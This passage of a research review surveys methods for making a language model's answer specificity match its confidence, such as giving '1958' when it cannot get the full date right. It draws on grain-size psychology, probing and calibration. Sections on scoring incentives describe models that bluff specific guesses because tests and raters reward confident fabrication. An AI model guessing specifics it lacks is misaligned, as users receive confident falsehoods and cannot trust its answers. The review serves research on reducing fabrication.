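# Matching a language model's level of detail to its confidence to reduce fabrication

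## Unsupported detail and the option of a less specific answer

Large language models often answer factual questions in more detail than they can get right. A model may have learned the year of an event but not the day, and it will usually give a day anyway. One remedy is to match the level of detail to the model's confidence, so that a model confident only of the year gives only the year. Researchers have tried to do this with prompts, changes to how a model generates and edits text, statistical thresholds, and changes to the model itself.

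In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 "When was Mark Bils born?" in December 2023 and sampled several answers, including 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are wrong but have the right year.

A *confabulation* is a fluent, specific statement that a model makes up because it lacks the knowledge, as with the three dates. "Fabrication" is a synonym. Many papers use "hallucination", a broader term that also covers mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. An answer's *specificity*, often called granularity, is how far it narrows the possibilities. The answer "22 March 1958" leaves one possible day, while "1958" leaves 365. "1958" is the *coarser answer* because the full date implies the year. An *answer hierarchy* orders the answers to one question from finest to coarsest.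 For the birthplace of a woman named Fiona Lewis, the hierarchy that Yona and colleagues built runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England.

A model's *internal confidence* is how strongly it supports an answer. Researchers estimate it from repeated samples, from the probabilities the model assigns to words, from its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), or from what the model reports when asked. Among the three Bils answers, each full date has the support of one and the year has the support of all three. A gap in this direction is what probability theory leads one to expect. If P(d) is the model's probability for day d, then

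P(1958) = sum of P(d) over all days d in 1958,

so the year can never have less support than any single day in it. A model that has learned only the year, and picks the day at random, puts 1/365 on each date and 1 on the year.

An answer with more support can still be wrong, since three samples can agree on the wrong year. Yona and colleagues also point out that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, "Russia" is a reasonable guess for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows about the person.

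Not every doubtful question has a useful, less specific answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The answers fall in three different months, and the only season that any two share is summer, which is also wrong. The right response here is "I don't know", so a system that matches detail to confidence still needs a way to decline.

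### Guessing, hedging, abstaining and coarsening

Faced with the Bils question, a model that has only the year can do four things.

The model can guess a full date, such as "22 March 1958". A correct guess gives the reader the whole date, but a wrong one looks the same as a date the model had learned. A reader who later finds the mistake may reject the correct year along with the wrong day.

A model can hedge by keeping the claim and adding words of doubt, as in "probably 22 March 1958". If the year is close to certain but the day is little more than a guess, the reader can't tell which part to doubt, because "probably" applies equally to both. The sentence is also literally false, since 22 March is not probable. Hedging makes more sense when a question has no less specific answer, as with most yes-or-no questions.

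Abstention, giving no substantive answer, avoids the false date but also discards the year. Yona and colleagues measured this loss by telling a version of PaLM 2, a Google model, to answer each question or say that it did not know. Errors fell from 42% of answers to 31%, while 17% of answers became "I don't know". The share of correct but coarse answers stayed at about 5%. By subtraction, correct answers at the finest level must have fallen from about 53% to about 47%, so the instruction removed roughly one correct answer for every two errors it prevented.

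A model that knows the year of an event but not the day can give the less specific answer, "1958". This is true and leaves out only what the model doesn't know. Someone who needs the day to fill in a form would be better served by "1958, but I don't know the day", which combines a less specific answer with an abstention on the rest. A system that replied "in the twentieth century" to every such question would rarely be wrong but hardly ever useful, so researchers score *informativeness*, how much a correct answer tells the reader, alongside correctness.

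### Grice's maxims

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described the norms that apply here in his account of ordinary conversation. His Cooperative Principle holds that people contribute what the conversation requires. Under its maxims of Quantity and Quality, speakers should be as informative as required and assert only what they have grounds for. These two maxims conflict when a listener wants more than the speaker knows.

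Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, apply this to language models. In their example, a speaker comes across the name Allan Peiper and knows no specifics about him, but can still tell from the context that he is an Australian, a cyclist or, at worst, a person. They call this move from a specific description to a more general one "Gricean retreat". Yona and colleagues describe the same habit with birthdays. People give the full date for their own son, perhaps a year or a decade for a celebrity, and say "I don't know" for a stranger.

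Grice's account also suggests why a less specific answer may not need a hedge. A listener who trusts the speaker to follow both maxims can infer from "1958" that the speaker does not know the day, because the speaker would otherwise have given it. But this inference depends on the speaker's habits, and if a model gives a full date whether or not it has learned one, its full dates are not evidence that it knows them.

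### How people choose a grain size

Psychologists call the level of detail in a report its grain size. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities and found that the rankings fitted a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the results. Respondents were given the correct number of United Nations members in 1987, 159, and compared two estimates of it, "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% judged "140–150" the better estimate, although only "50–300" contains the correct number.

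Yaniv and Foster measure the accuracy of such an interval by its error relative to its claimed precision, (t − m)/g, where t is the true value, m the midpoint and g the width. Ignoring sign, "140–150" scores 14/10 = 1.4 and "50–300" scores 16/250, about 0.06. The wide interval is far more accurate by this measure, but respondents preferred the narrow one. A near miss in a count may bother people less than a wrong name would, so the 90% figure may not hold for every kind of fact. Still, the result suggests that readers will not automatically welcome a vaguer answer because it is safer.

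Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied the people giving the answers. A witness who cannot say that an accident happened at 5:17 may be able to say it happened between 5:00 and 5:30, or in the late afternoon. The simplest rule they propose is to give the most specific answer whose estimated chance of being correct exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. Most methods for language models are versions of this rule.

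In their first experiment, 40 students each gave a fine and a coarse answer to 40 general-knowledge questions, such as dating the fall of the Berlin Wall to within two years and to within ten. The students then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. They chose the fine answer 41% of the time. The answers they chose were right 59% of the time, compared with 32% for all the fine answers and 75% for all the coarse ones. Their choices also followed what they knew, since the fine answers they chose were right 50% of the time, compared with 21% for the fine answers they held back.

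A second experiment also asked students how confident they were in their answers. Confidence in the fine answer was the best predictor of whether a student gave it, as the threshold rule implies. But students were overconfident, especially about fine answers. On average, they gave their fine answers a 45% chance of being right, but only 28% were. They gave their coarse answers a 71% chance, and 65% were right. At any given level of stated confidence, a coarse answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be correct than a fine one. Using one threshold for both grain sizes therefore lets through too many fine answers, and the same would happen with a language model that had the same bias.

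Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, revised the model by adding a second criterion, a minimum level of informativeness. Someone who knows very little may have no answer that is both likely enough to be correct and informative enough to be worth giving. People in that position often gave more specific answers than their confidence supported, though they could avoid this by answering "don't know" when that option was available. Human behaviour is therefore an imperfect standard for machines to copy, but the second criterion seems right, because at some point abstaining is better than giving an even vaguer answer.

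### Why models give too much detail

The training text is probably part of the explanation. Biographies tend to give full dates, so a model trained on them learns to include a day and a month. It may not learn the correct day, because the format appears in thousands of documents and a given person's birthday perhaps in only one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

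Srinivas and colleagues tested the preference for specifics in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave to a wrong specific completion and to a correct generic one, such as "a region in his country" for a birthplace. The smaller models favoured the generic completion, but the larger ones favoured the specific one, even for invented people, who lie outside the *knowledge boundary* (the limit of what a model learned in training). This happened even though the models' activations differed between real and invented names. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that larger models learn the style of online text, which is usually specific because its purpose is to inform. One weakness of the test is that some of the generic completions, such as "his hometown", seldom follow "was born in", so a model might give them a low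 probability simply because the wording is odd.

Later training does not necessarily remove the habit. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list facts about people who do not exist. The fabricated share of the answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. On lists with real answers, versions also trained to follow instructions fabricated more, on average, than versions without that training. These models are old now, but the result fits a second explanation, which concerns scoring.

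Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never does worse on average. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing on an exam, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn". A model that never guesses will rank below an otherwise identical model that always does, and developers who tune their models for such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

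A less specific answer scores no better than abstention under this scheme. Yona and colleagues observe that standard tests compare an answer with references at a single level of detail, usually the finest. If the answer key gives only "1 December 1958" for Bils, then "1958" scores 0, while a random day in 1958 has an expected score of 1/365.

Human preferences may also encourage guessing. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for a plausible fabrication than for admitting ignorance. The United Nations result also lends some support to this. One reason, according to Yaniv and Foster, is that listeners can judge how informative an answer is as soon as they hear it but have to wait to find out whether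 it is accurate. A rater who does not look up the date is in the same position. None of this evidence measures how much of any particular model's guessing comes from its incentives.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives figures current to early December 2026. It tests models on 3,000 open-answer questions without tools such as web search. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

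Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads the benchmark with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is in effect the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, and the current version is harder, so the progress is large. But wrong answers still make up more than half of the 21% the model failed to get right, and in those cases it could have declined or given a less specific answer.

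Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model can reach a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it might get wrong, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* combines the two in the firm's overall index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy on these questions and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A partial answer doesn't count as a hallucination, but it adds nothing to accuracy, so even in this index a model earns no credit for the part it got right.

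## Whether models register what they do not know

A model can't match its level of detail to its confidence unless its internal state differs between facts it knows and facts it doesn't. Such a difference may exist without affecting what the model writes. For example, a researcher may be able to tell from a model's activations that a name is unfamiliar, even though the model writes the same kind of sentence about familiar and unfamiliar names. Psychologists distinguish *monitoring*, or assessing one's own thinking, from *control*, or acting on that assessment, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models.

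Srinivas and colleagues argue that models have the information they need for a Gricean retreat, the move to a more general description, but don't use it.

### A benchmark of real and invented subjects

They built their benchmark from T-REx, a dataset that pairs facts in the Wikidata database with Wikipedia sentences stating them. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Allan Peiper, "born in" and Victoria. Of T-REx's 46 relations, they kept eight in which a subject has only one right object: where a person was born or died, where a company began or has its headquarters, which network first aired a programme, which company owns a product, what genre a musician plays and what position an athlete plays. This gave them about 4,500 samples.

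For each real subject, Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, invented names that suggested a similar background, so an Australian cyclist would get an Australian-sounding substitute. Each prompt had three lengths. The shortest is just "Allan Peiper was born in". The middle one adds the Wikipedia sentence's description of him as a former cyclist who rode in five Tours de France, and the longest puts one or two sentences of introduction before that. A clean-up step removed words such as "Australian" that would give the answer away. Gemma also wrote ten generic substitutes for each object, such as "a region in his country".

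Srinivas and colleagues tested the Pythia models. These are old and weak, but they were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text, so anyone can count how often a name appears in their training data. The researchers checked 1,000 names per relation. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name no more than twice. Few studies can check a knowledge boundary this directly, because most developers don't publish their training data.

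### What the probes can read

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Srinivas and colleagues used logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. One probe reads the activations at the end of the subject's name and predicts whether the name is real or invented. Another reads them just before the completion starts and predicts whether the completion will be specific, like "Victoria", or generic, like "a region in Australia".

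They scored both probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the name probe it has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random real name gets a higher score than a random invented one).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the names, so even a high value can't be used to choose the score at which a system should start to doubt a name.

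The name probe scored above 90% on Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters, and less on smaller ones. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. It did worst on places of birth and death, possibly because the invented names for those relations appeared most often in the Pile. The scores are good evidence that the activations differ between names the model has seen and names it hasn't. Some of the score could still come from the style of the invented names, since a language model wrote all of them.

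The specificity probe was no better than chance in early layers and improved strongly with depth. It also did better when the model always wrote its most probable next word than when it picked words at random according to their probabilities. Good performance in late layers is expected, because the model computes its next word from the activations at the position this probe reads. By the last layer, those activations must encode whether "Victoria" or "a" comes next. The probe may help with intervening before the word appears, but it doesn't show that the model weighed a specific answer against a generic one.

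### What the models write

To test whether the models act on these signals, Srinivas and colleagues let the 1.4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models complete the prompts freely. Another model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, judged whether each completion followed from the true answer and whether it was specific or generic. It agreed with human annotators 94% of the time on truth and 87% on specificity. A model that retreated to generic answers when it lacked knowledge would be specific about real subjects and generic about invented ones. The Pythia models overwhelmingly gave specific answers about both, so they were often right about real subjects but fabricated details about invented ones.

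This might happen because a model writes one word at a time, so it may start a place name by chance and then have to finish it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore also measured the models' preferences between complete answers, using *surprisal*. The surprisal of a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so more likely words have lower surprisal. The earlier finding that the larger models prefer wrong specific completions to correct generic ones comes from comparing average surprisals.

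The preference for specifics also grew as the prompt got longer, even though the extra sentences about an invented cyclist contained nothing about where he was born. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the added information makes the models overconfident. Another possibility is that a longer prompt looks more like an encyclopedia entry, where a place name usually comes next.

The comparison across sizes is probably the best evidence that Pythia models don't use the signal to choose their level of detail. With larger models, the probe separated real names from invented ones more accurately, yet the models' preferences moved further towards specific answers.

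It is less clear how far the conclusion extends. Pythia models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or answer questions. That training rewards continuing an encyclopedia-like sentence with a place name. A probe's success shows only that a classifier can extract the information. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

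### A signal that chat models use

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran this kind of test on Gemma 2, an earlier Google model family. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. In the base models, they found some directions active almost only on names the model had learned something about, and others active almost only on unfamiliar names. The same directions distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names of basketball players, films, cities and songs.

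They then tested the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction to its activations made it refuse nearly all questions about unknown subjects, and even about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. When they added the familiar-name direction instead, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models, but they suggest that chat training connected refusal to a signal the base model already had. Pythia's lack of a policy is therefore weak evidence about models that receive further training.

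This signal concerns names, however, and a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied 12,293 completions by Llama 3 8B, a Meta model. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. Some errors depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. For example, if a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association between him and the city, but one that doesn't answer the question. Standard detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 48% to 69%, compared with 86% to 93% for errors that depended little on the name.

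Errors from a learned association made up 16% of all errors in the study, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects. A signal for familiar names doesn't detect these errors. It also helps little in the case of Mark Bils, where the model gets the year right and the day wrong, because a model that has learned the year has presumably seen the name. The signal could stop a model from giving specifics about someone unfamiliar, but it can't be used to decide how much detail to give about someone the model has learned only some facts about, which is when a less specific answer is most useful.

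### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A signal about the answer itself would be more useful than one about the name. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in four models trained to follow instructions: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In a four-phase experiment, they asked each model 1,000 factual questions with four answer options each.

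In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave its choice and rescaled it to match how often such choices were right. This measured the models' confidence before they had the option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time. It abstained more often where its Phase 1 confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, the topic and wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text, although most of the variation remained unexplained. The fitted model was

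P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The *implicit threshold* is the confidence at which this probability is one half. Nobody gave the models a threshold in this phase, but the fits put it at about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. The GPT-4o figure is sensitive to the choice of model, since the coefficients of a version with confidence alone imply about 56%.

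In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues changed the signal directly through activation steering, using Gemma because they had access to its activations. They subtracted Gemma's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

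In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less where its Phase 1 confidence was higher, and the two effects were about equally strong. But when its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction called for an answer.

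The steering result, which seems the most decisive of these, has a weakness. Kumaran and colleagues picked the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining. The steering vector may therefore push the model directly towards or away from abstaining, in addition to any effect on its confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they measure those shifts by nearly the same gap, and Gemma abstains whenever abstention is its most probable option, so it is hard to separate the supposed cause from the effect. Phases 2 and 4 avoid this problem by using confidence measured before the model had the option to abstain, but they show only that this confidence correlates with abstention. Together with the refusal experiments on Gemma 2, the evidence makes it likely that some instruction-trained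 models use an internal signal when deciding whether to answer.

Models may need strong prompting to abstain. In Phase 2, Kumaran and colleagues' prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. In Phase 4, Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so they generated 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

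Abstaining also reduced the number of correct answers. Between Phases 1 and 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 36.3% of questions to 13.4%, but its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, a loss of about three correct answers for every two errors avoided.

### Why the same signal does not set the level of detail

A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer without using it to decide how specific to be. It can abstain by giving the same response to every question. In the multiple-choice experiment, that response was the number 5, which the prompt recommended. Chat training also provides examples of declining, and Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included such examples in Gemma 2's training. A less specific answer depends on the question, such as a year for a birthday, a country for a birthplace, or a nationality for an author. The model has to come up with that answer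 itself, usually without the prompt indicating that it would be acceptable.

Choosing a level of detail also takes more information than the model's confidence in its most specific answer. Suppose one model gives a probability of 1/365 to each day in 1958, and another gives 1/365 to each of 365 days spread over 73 years, five in each year. Both have a confidence of about 0.3% in their best date, so a threshold on that number would make both abstain. But the first model's confidence in its best year is 100%, while the second's is 5/365, or about 1.4%, so the first should answer "1958" and the second should abstain. A system can distinguish these cases only if it has a measure of confidence at each level of the answer hierarchy, and none of the experiments above shows that a model computes such a measure before it answers.

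Word order may make this harder for dates. Once the model has written "Mark Bils was born on", it is committed to giving a day, and in "22 March 1958" the year, which is the part it can get right, comes last. The surprisal test suggests that early commitment isn't the whole explanation for places, companies and music genres, but none of its eight relations involves a date.

### Evidence from newer models

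In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four recent instruction-trained models when and where well-known people were born and died. By default, the models gave more detail than they could get right. Reducing every date to its year raised date accuracy from 38% to 75% for Ministral 3 3B and from 50% to 83% for Gemma 4 31B. Some of the gain may come from historical figures for whom Wikidata records only a year, because the study marks a more exact date for them as wrong. Even so, these two models often had the right year when they gave the wrong day.

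A model can fail to use available information about its confidence when it answers. Asked when the film director David Lean died, Gemma 4 31B answered 20 April 1991, but he died on 16 April. When Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to the question, all 20 agreed on April 1991. The samples supported the month, but the model's ordinary answer also gave a day. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. All 20 of the same model's samples put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, but he was born in 1893. Ellinger and Groh then fine-tuned four models, and all four gave less specific answers more often when confidence was low, so models can learn to match their level of detail to their confidence.

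*Granuscore* (2026) compares the specificity of correct and wrong answers across 16,689 questions and five models, including DeepSeek V3.2. It uses an automatic measure on which higher scores mean less specific text. Wrong answers averaged 66.0 and correct ones 69.6, so the models were more specific when they were wrong. A model that became less specific when unsure would tend to show the opposite. But the questions they got wrong were also more specific, at 65.4 compared with 70.1, so the models may have just matched the question's level of detail. That still suggests they weren't adjusting for confidence, but it is weaker evidence than the David Lean example.

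Models that reason at length before answering behave differently when they lack a fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a study of five open models, found that they spent up to twice as much reasoning on facts they didn't know as on facts they did. At least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts still led to a wrong answer. The extra reasoning might reflect an internal signal that the model doesn't know the fact, or it might just result from a failed search for an answer.

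Results from Pythia, or even from GPT-4o, may understate what the strongest current models can do with their confidence. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), one group of researchers found that models such as GPT-5 can report on their own decision processes about as well as people can, and that GPT-4o could not.

A separate program can also act on a model's confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a program that collects a model's estimates of success before and after each attempt at a problem and uses them to decide whether to try again or stop. A similar program could use such estimates to choose between "22 March 1958" and "1958", if they are reliable at both levels of detail.

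## Choosing a measure of the model's confidence

A system choosing between "22 March 1958" and "1958" needs a confidence score for each. The scores should rank right answers above wrong ones and be comparable across levels of detail. In particular, "1958" should never score lower than a date in 1958. The several methods for producing such scores differ in how much computation they need, what access to the model they require, and whether they preserve this ordering.

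### Agreement among sampled answers

The most direct method is to ask the question many times, with random sampling on, and count how often the answers agree. Suppose a model is asked 20 times where a little-known chemist was born. It answers Lyon seven times, Paris five times, Marseille four times, Grenoble twice, and Geneva and Brussels once each. Lyon, the most common answer, has 35% of the votes. Lyon and Grenoble are in the same region, which gets 9 votes, or 45%. France gets 18 votes, or 90%, and Europe gets all 20. Ellinger and Groh take the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 samples support, here "France". With so few samples the estimate is rough, and the standard error on the 90% is about 7 percentage points.

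Votes counted this way always respect the ordering, since every vote for Lyon is also a vote for France. The difficulty is deciding which answers count as the same. "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon" differ as text but not in meaning, so many systems use semantic clustering, in which a second model puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. *Semantic entropy* then summarizes the disagreement as

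H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of samples in each group. It is 0 when all the samples agree. In the example it is about 1.57 for cities and 0.39 for countries.

After clustering the answers, a system still has to convert each one to its coarser versions and count again to find the right level of detail. "Lyon" and "Marseille" don't imply each other, so they fall into separate groups, and a system that used only the entropy of the cities would probably abstain. A short program can convert dates, but for places Ellinger and Groh look up the region and country in Wikidata. They point out that this assumes a model that names a city can also identify its country. That assumption seems safe for Lyon but less so for a small village.

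Sampling works with any model that accepts questions, but 20 answers take about 20 times as much compute as one. It is also awkward for long texts, because two sampled biographies may not mention the same facts.

### Token log-probability

A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The usual score for an answer of m tokens is the average

(1/m) × Σ log p(token i | question and earlier tokens).

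Averaging stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. *Perplexity*, another common measure, is the exponential of minus this average, so it ranks answers identically. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model computes these probabilities anyway. However, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial services usually hide them.

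Log-probability is a poor way to compare levels of detail. The probability of the answer "France" is the probability that the model would write "France", which is different from the probability it gives to a birthplace in France. The model in the example always named a city, so it might give the one-word answer "France" a very low probability even though 90% of its answers were French cities. The correct figure would be the total probability of every answer that implies France, and counting the sampled answers that imply France is a practical way to estimate it.

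### Stated confidence and P(True)

Another option is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence, requires one short extra call but no access to the model's internals. It can also be used to score any sentence, including "She was born in France".

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use it to score *atomic claims*, short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information. They list all the claims from an answer in one prompt and ask the model for about a sentence of reasoning and a score for each. To score less specific versions of a claim, they use a second prompt that includes the original claim's score and tells the model that a more general claim should score higher. This instruction helps keep the scores in order, but a rise in score from "Lyon" to "France"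 then partly reflects the instruction.

*P(True)* replaces the number with a yes-or-no judgement. The model reads a claim and judges whether it is true, and the score is

P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)),

where p(True) and p(False) are the probabilities of the two words as its reply. This takes one short pass per claim and can be applied at any level of detail, but it requires token probabilities.

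Both methods show the model a claim, and seeing a claim can raise the model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is may be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They tested for suggestibility on 1,000 trivia questions by adding up the P(True) scores that Qwen3-8B gave to ten candidate answers per question. The total was higher, on average, for questions the model got wrong. Many scores were also close to the maximum, so any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

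To fix this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model generate rival answers and score each one separately. If all the scores, including the original, add up to more than 1, they divide the original score by the total. For example, if 1980 and 1990 are the only candidates and each gets 60%, each score becomes 0.6/1.2 = 50%. If ten different years each got 60%, each score would become 10%. A rival counts only to the extent that it contradicts the claim, so "1980" does not count against "4 May 1980", and a system could repeat the procedure separately for dates and years. They then average the result with agreement among samples. With ten model calls in total, this combination outperformed agreement among 100 samples.

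### Recognizing the answer among distractors

Ellinger and Groh use rival answers differently, to find out how much detail a model can recognize. At each level of detail, they compare the average log-probability of the correct answer with those of 20 wrong answers of the same kind, such as 20 other nationalities. The model passes a level if the correct answer scores higher than all 20. It gets credit for the most specific level it passes, provided it also passes every coarser level.

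Comparing nationalities only with other nationalities avoids the problem with log-probability described above. A model choosing at random would pass a single level about one time in 21. Scoring the 21 short strings at each level takes little compute, but someone has to supply the correct answer, so the test is suited to building training data and not to answering new questions. Recognizing an answer also doesn't show that the model could have produced it unaided, as Ellinger and Groh acknowledge.

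### Probes and the origin of stated confidence

A linear probe can estimate confidence from the model's activations. The probes described earlier detected unfamiliar names, but a probe can also learn to predict accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80.

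Training such a probe requires open weights, known answers and many samples, but each reading afterwards takes almost no computation. Because the probe reads the activations before the model has answered, it scores the question as a whole and cannot compare the model's confidence in "Lyon" with its confidence in "France". A developer would need a separate probe for each level of detail, such as one that predicts whether the model will get the country right.

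Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict the confidence the model stated. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 would mean the same direction). They conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence. They then steered the stated confidence towards the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15–36 percentage points, depending on the model, to 3–11.

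Stated confidence may still rank answers usefully despite the orthogonality result. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually close to orthogonal. The values along two orthogonal directions can also be correlated, if the activations tend to move along both at once. Miao and Ungar also found a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when they defined the directions by differences between average activations.

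That similarity fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model to both rate its confidence and solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute the change to interference from reasoning, but their prompt asks for the rating first, so the written solution can't have affected the rating. Whatever the cause, it seems sensible to ask for confidence in a separate call.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence in an answer only when asked to rate it afterwards. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In one experiment, they copied activations from the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence answer. This lowered the model's stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence answers did not lower it.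 The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the model appears to form an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later.

Token log-probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities, but it was no better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 71% compared with 75% for average log-probability.

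Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem they had not yet attempted, while Gemma rated a particular answer. Rating a particular answer is closer to what a system needs when it chooses a level of detail. If the estimate forms at the end of each answer, it is probably better to have the model rate "France" as a separate answer than to infer its score from the score for "Lyon".

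### Good ranking with poor calibration

Goren and colleagues compared stated confidence, log-probability and P(True) on biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. For atomic claims, stated confidence had an AUROC of 74%, the best log-probability score had 69%, and P(True) had 35%. When they included the less specific versions of each claim, the figures were 74%, 70% and 52%. They also used each measure in their full system, which replaces uncertain claims with less specific ones. Averaged over all levels of information kept, 44% of claims were wrong with stated confidence, 52% with log-probability and 69% with P(True).

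Stated confidence clearly performed best in this comparison, though the test covers only one model and one dataset. P(True)'s AUROC of 35% is worse than guessing, which means wrong claims tended to get higher scores than right ones. Stated confidence may have done better because its prompt lets the model write out some reasoning first, while P(True) depends on a single word. Log-probability may also have been at a disadvantage, because Goren and colleagues had to feed rewritten claims back into the model and could not use the probabilities from the original text.

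The comparison says little about *calibration*, or whether claims with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

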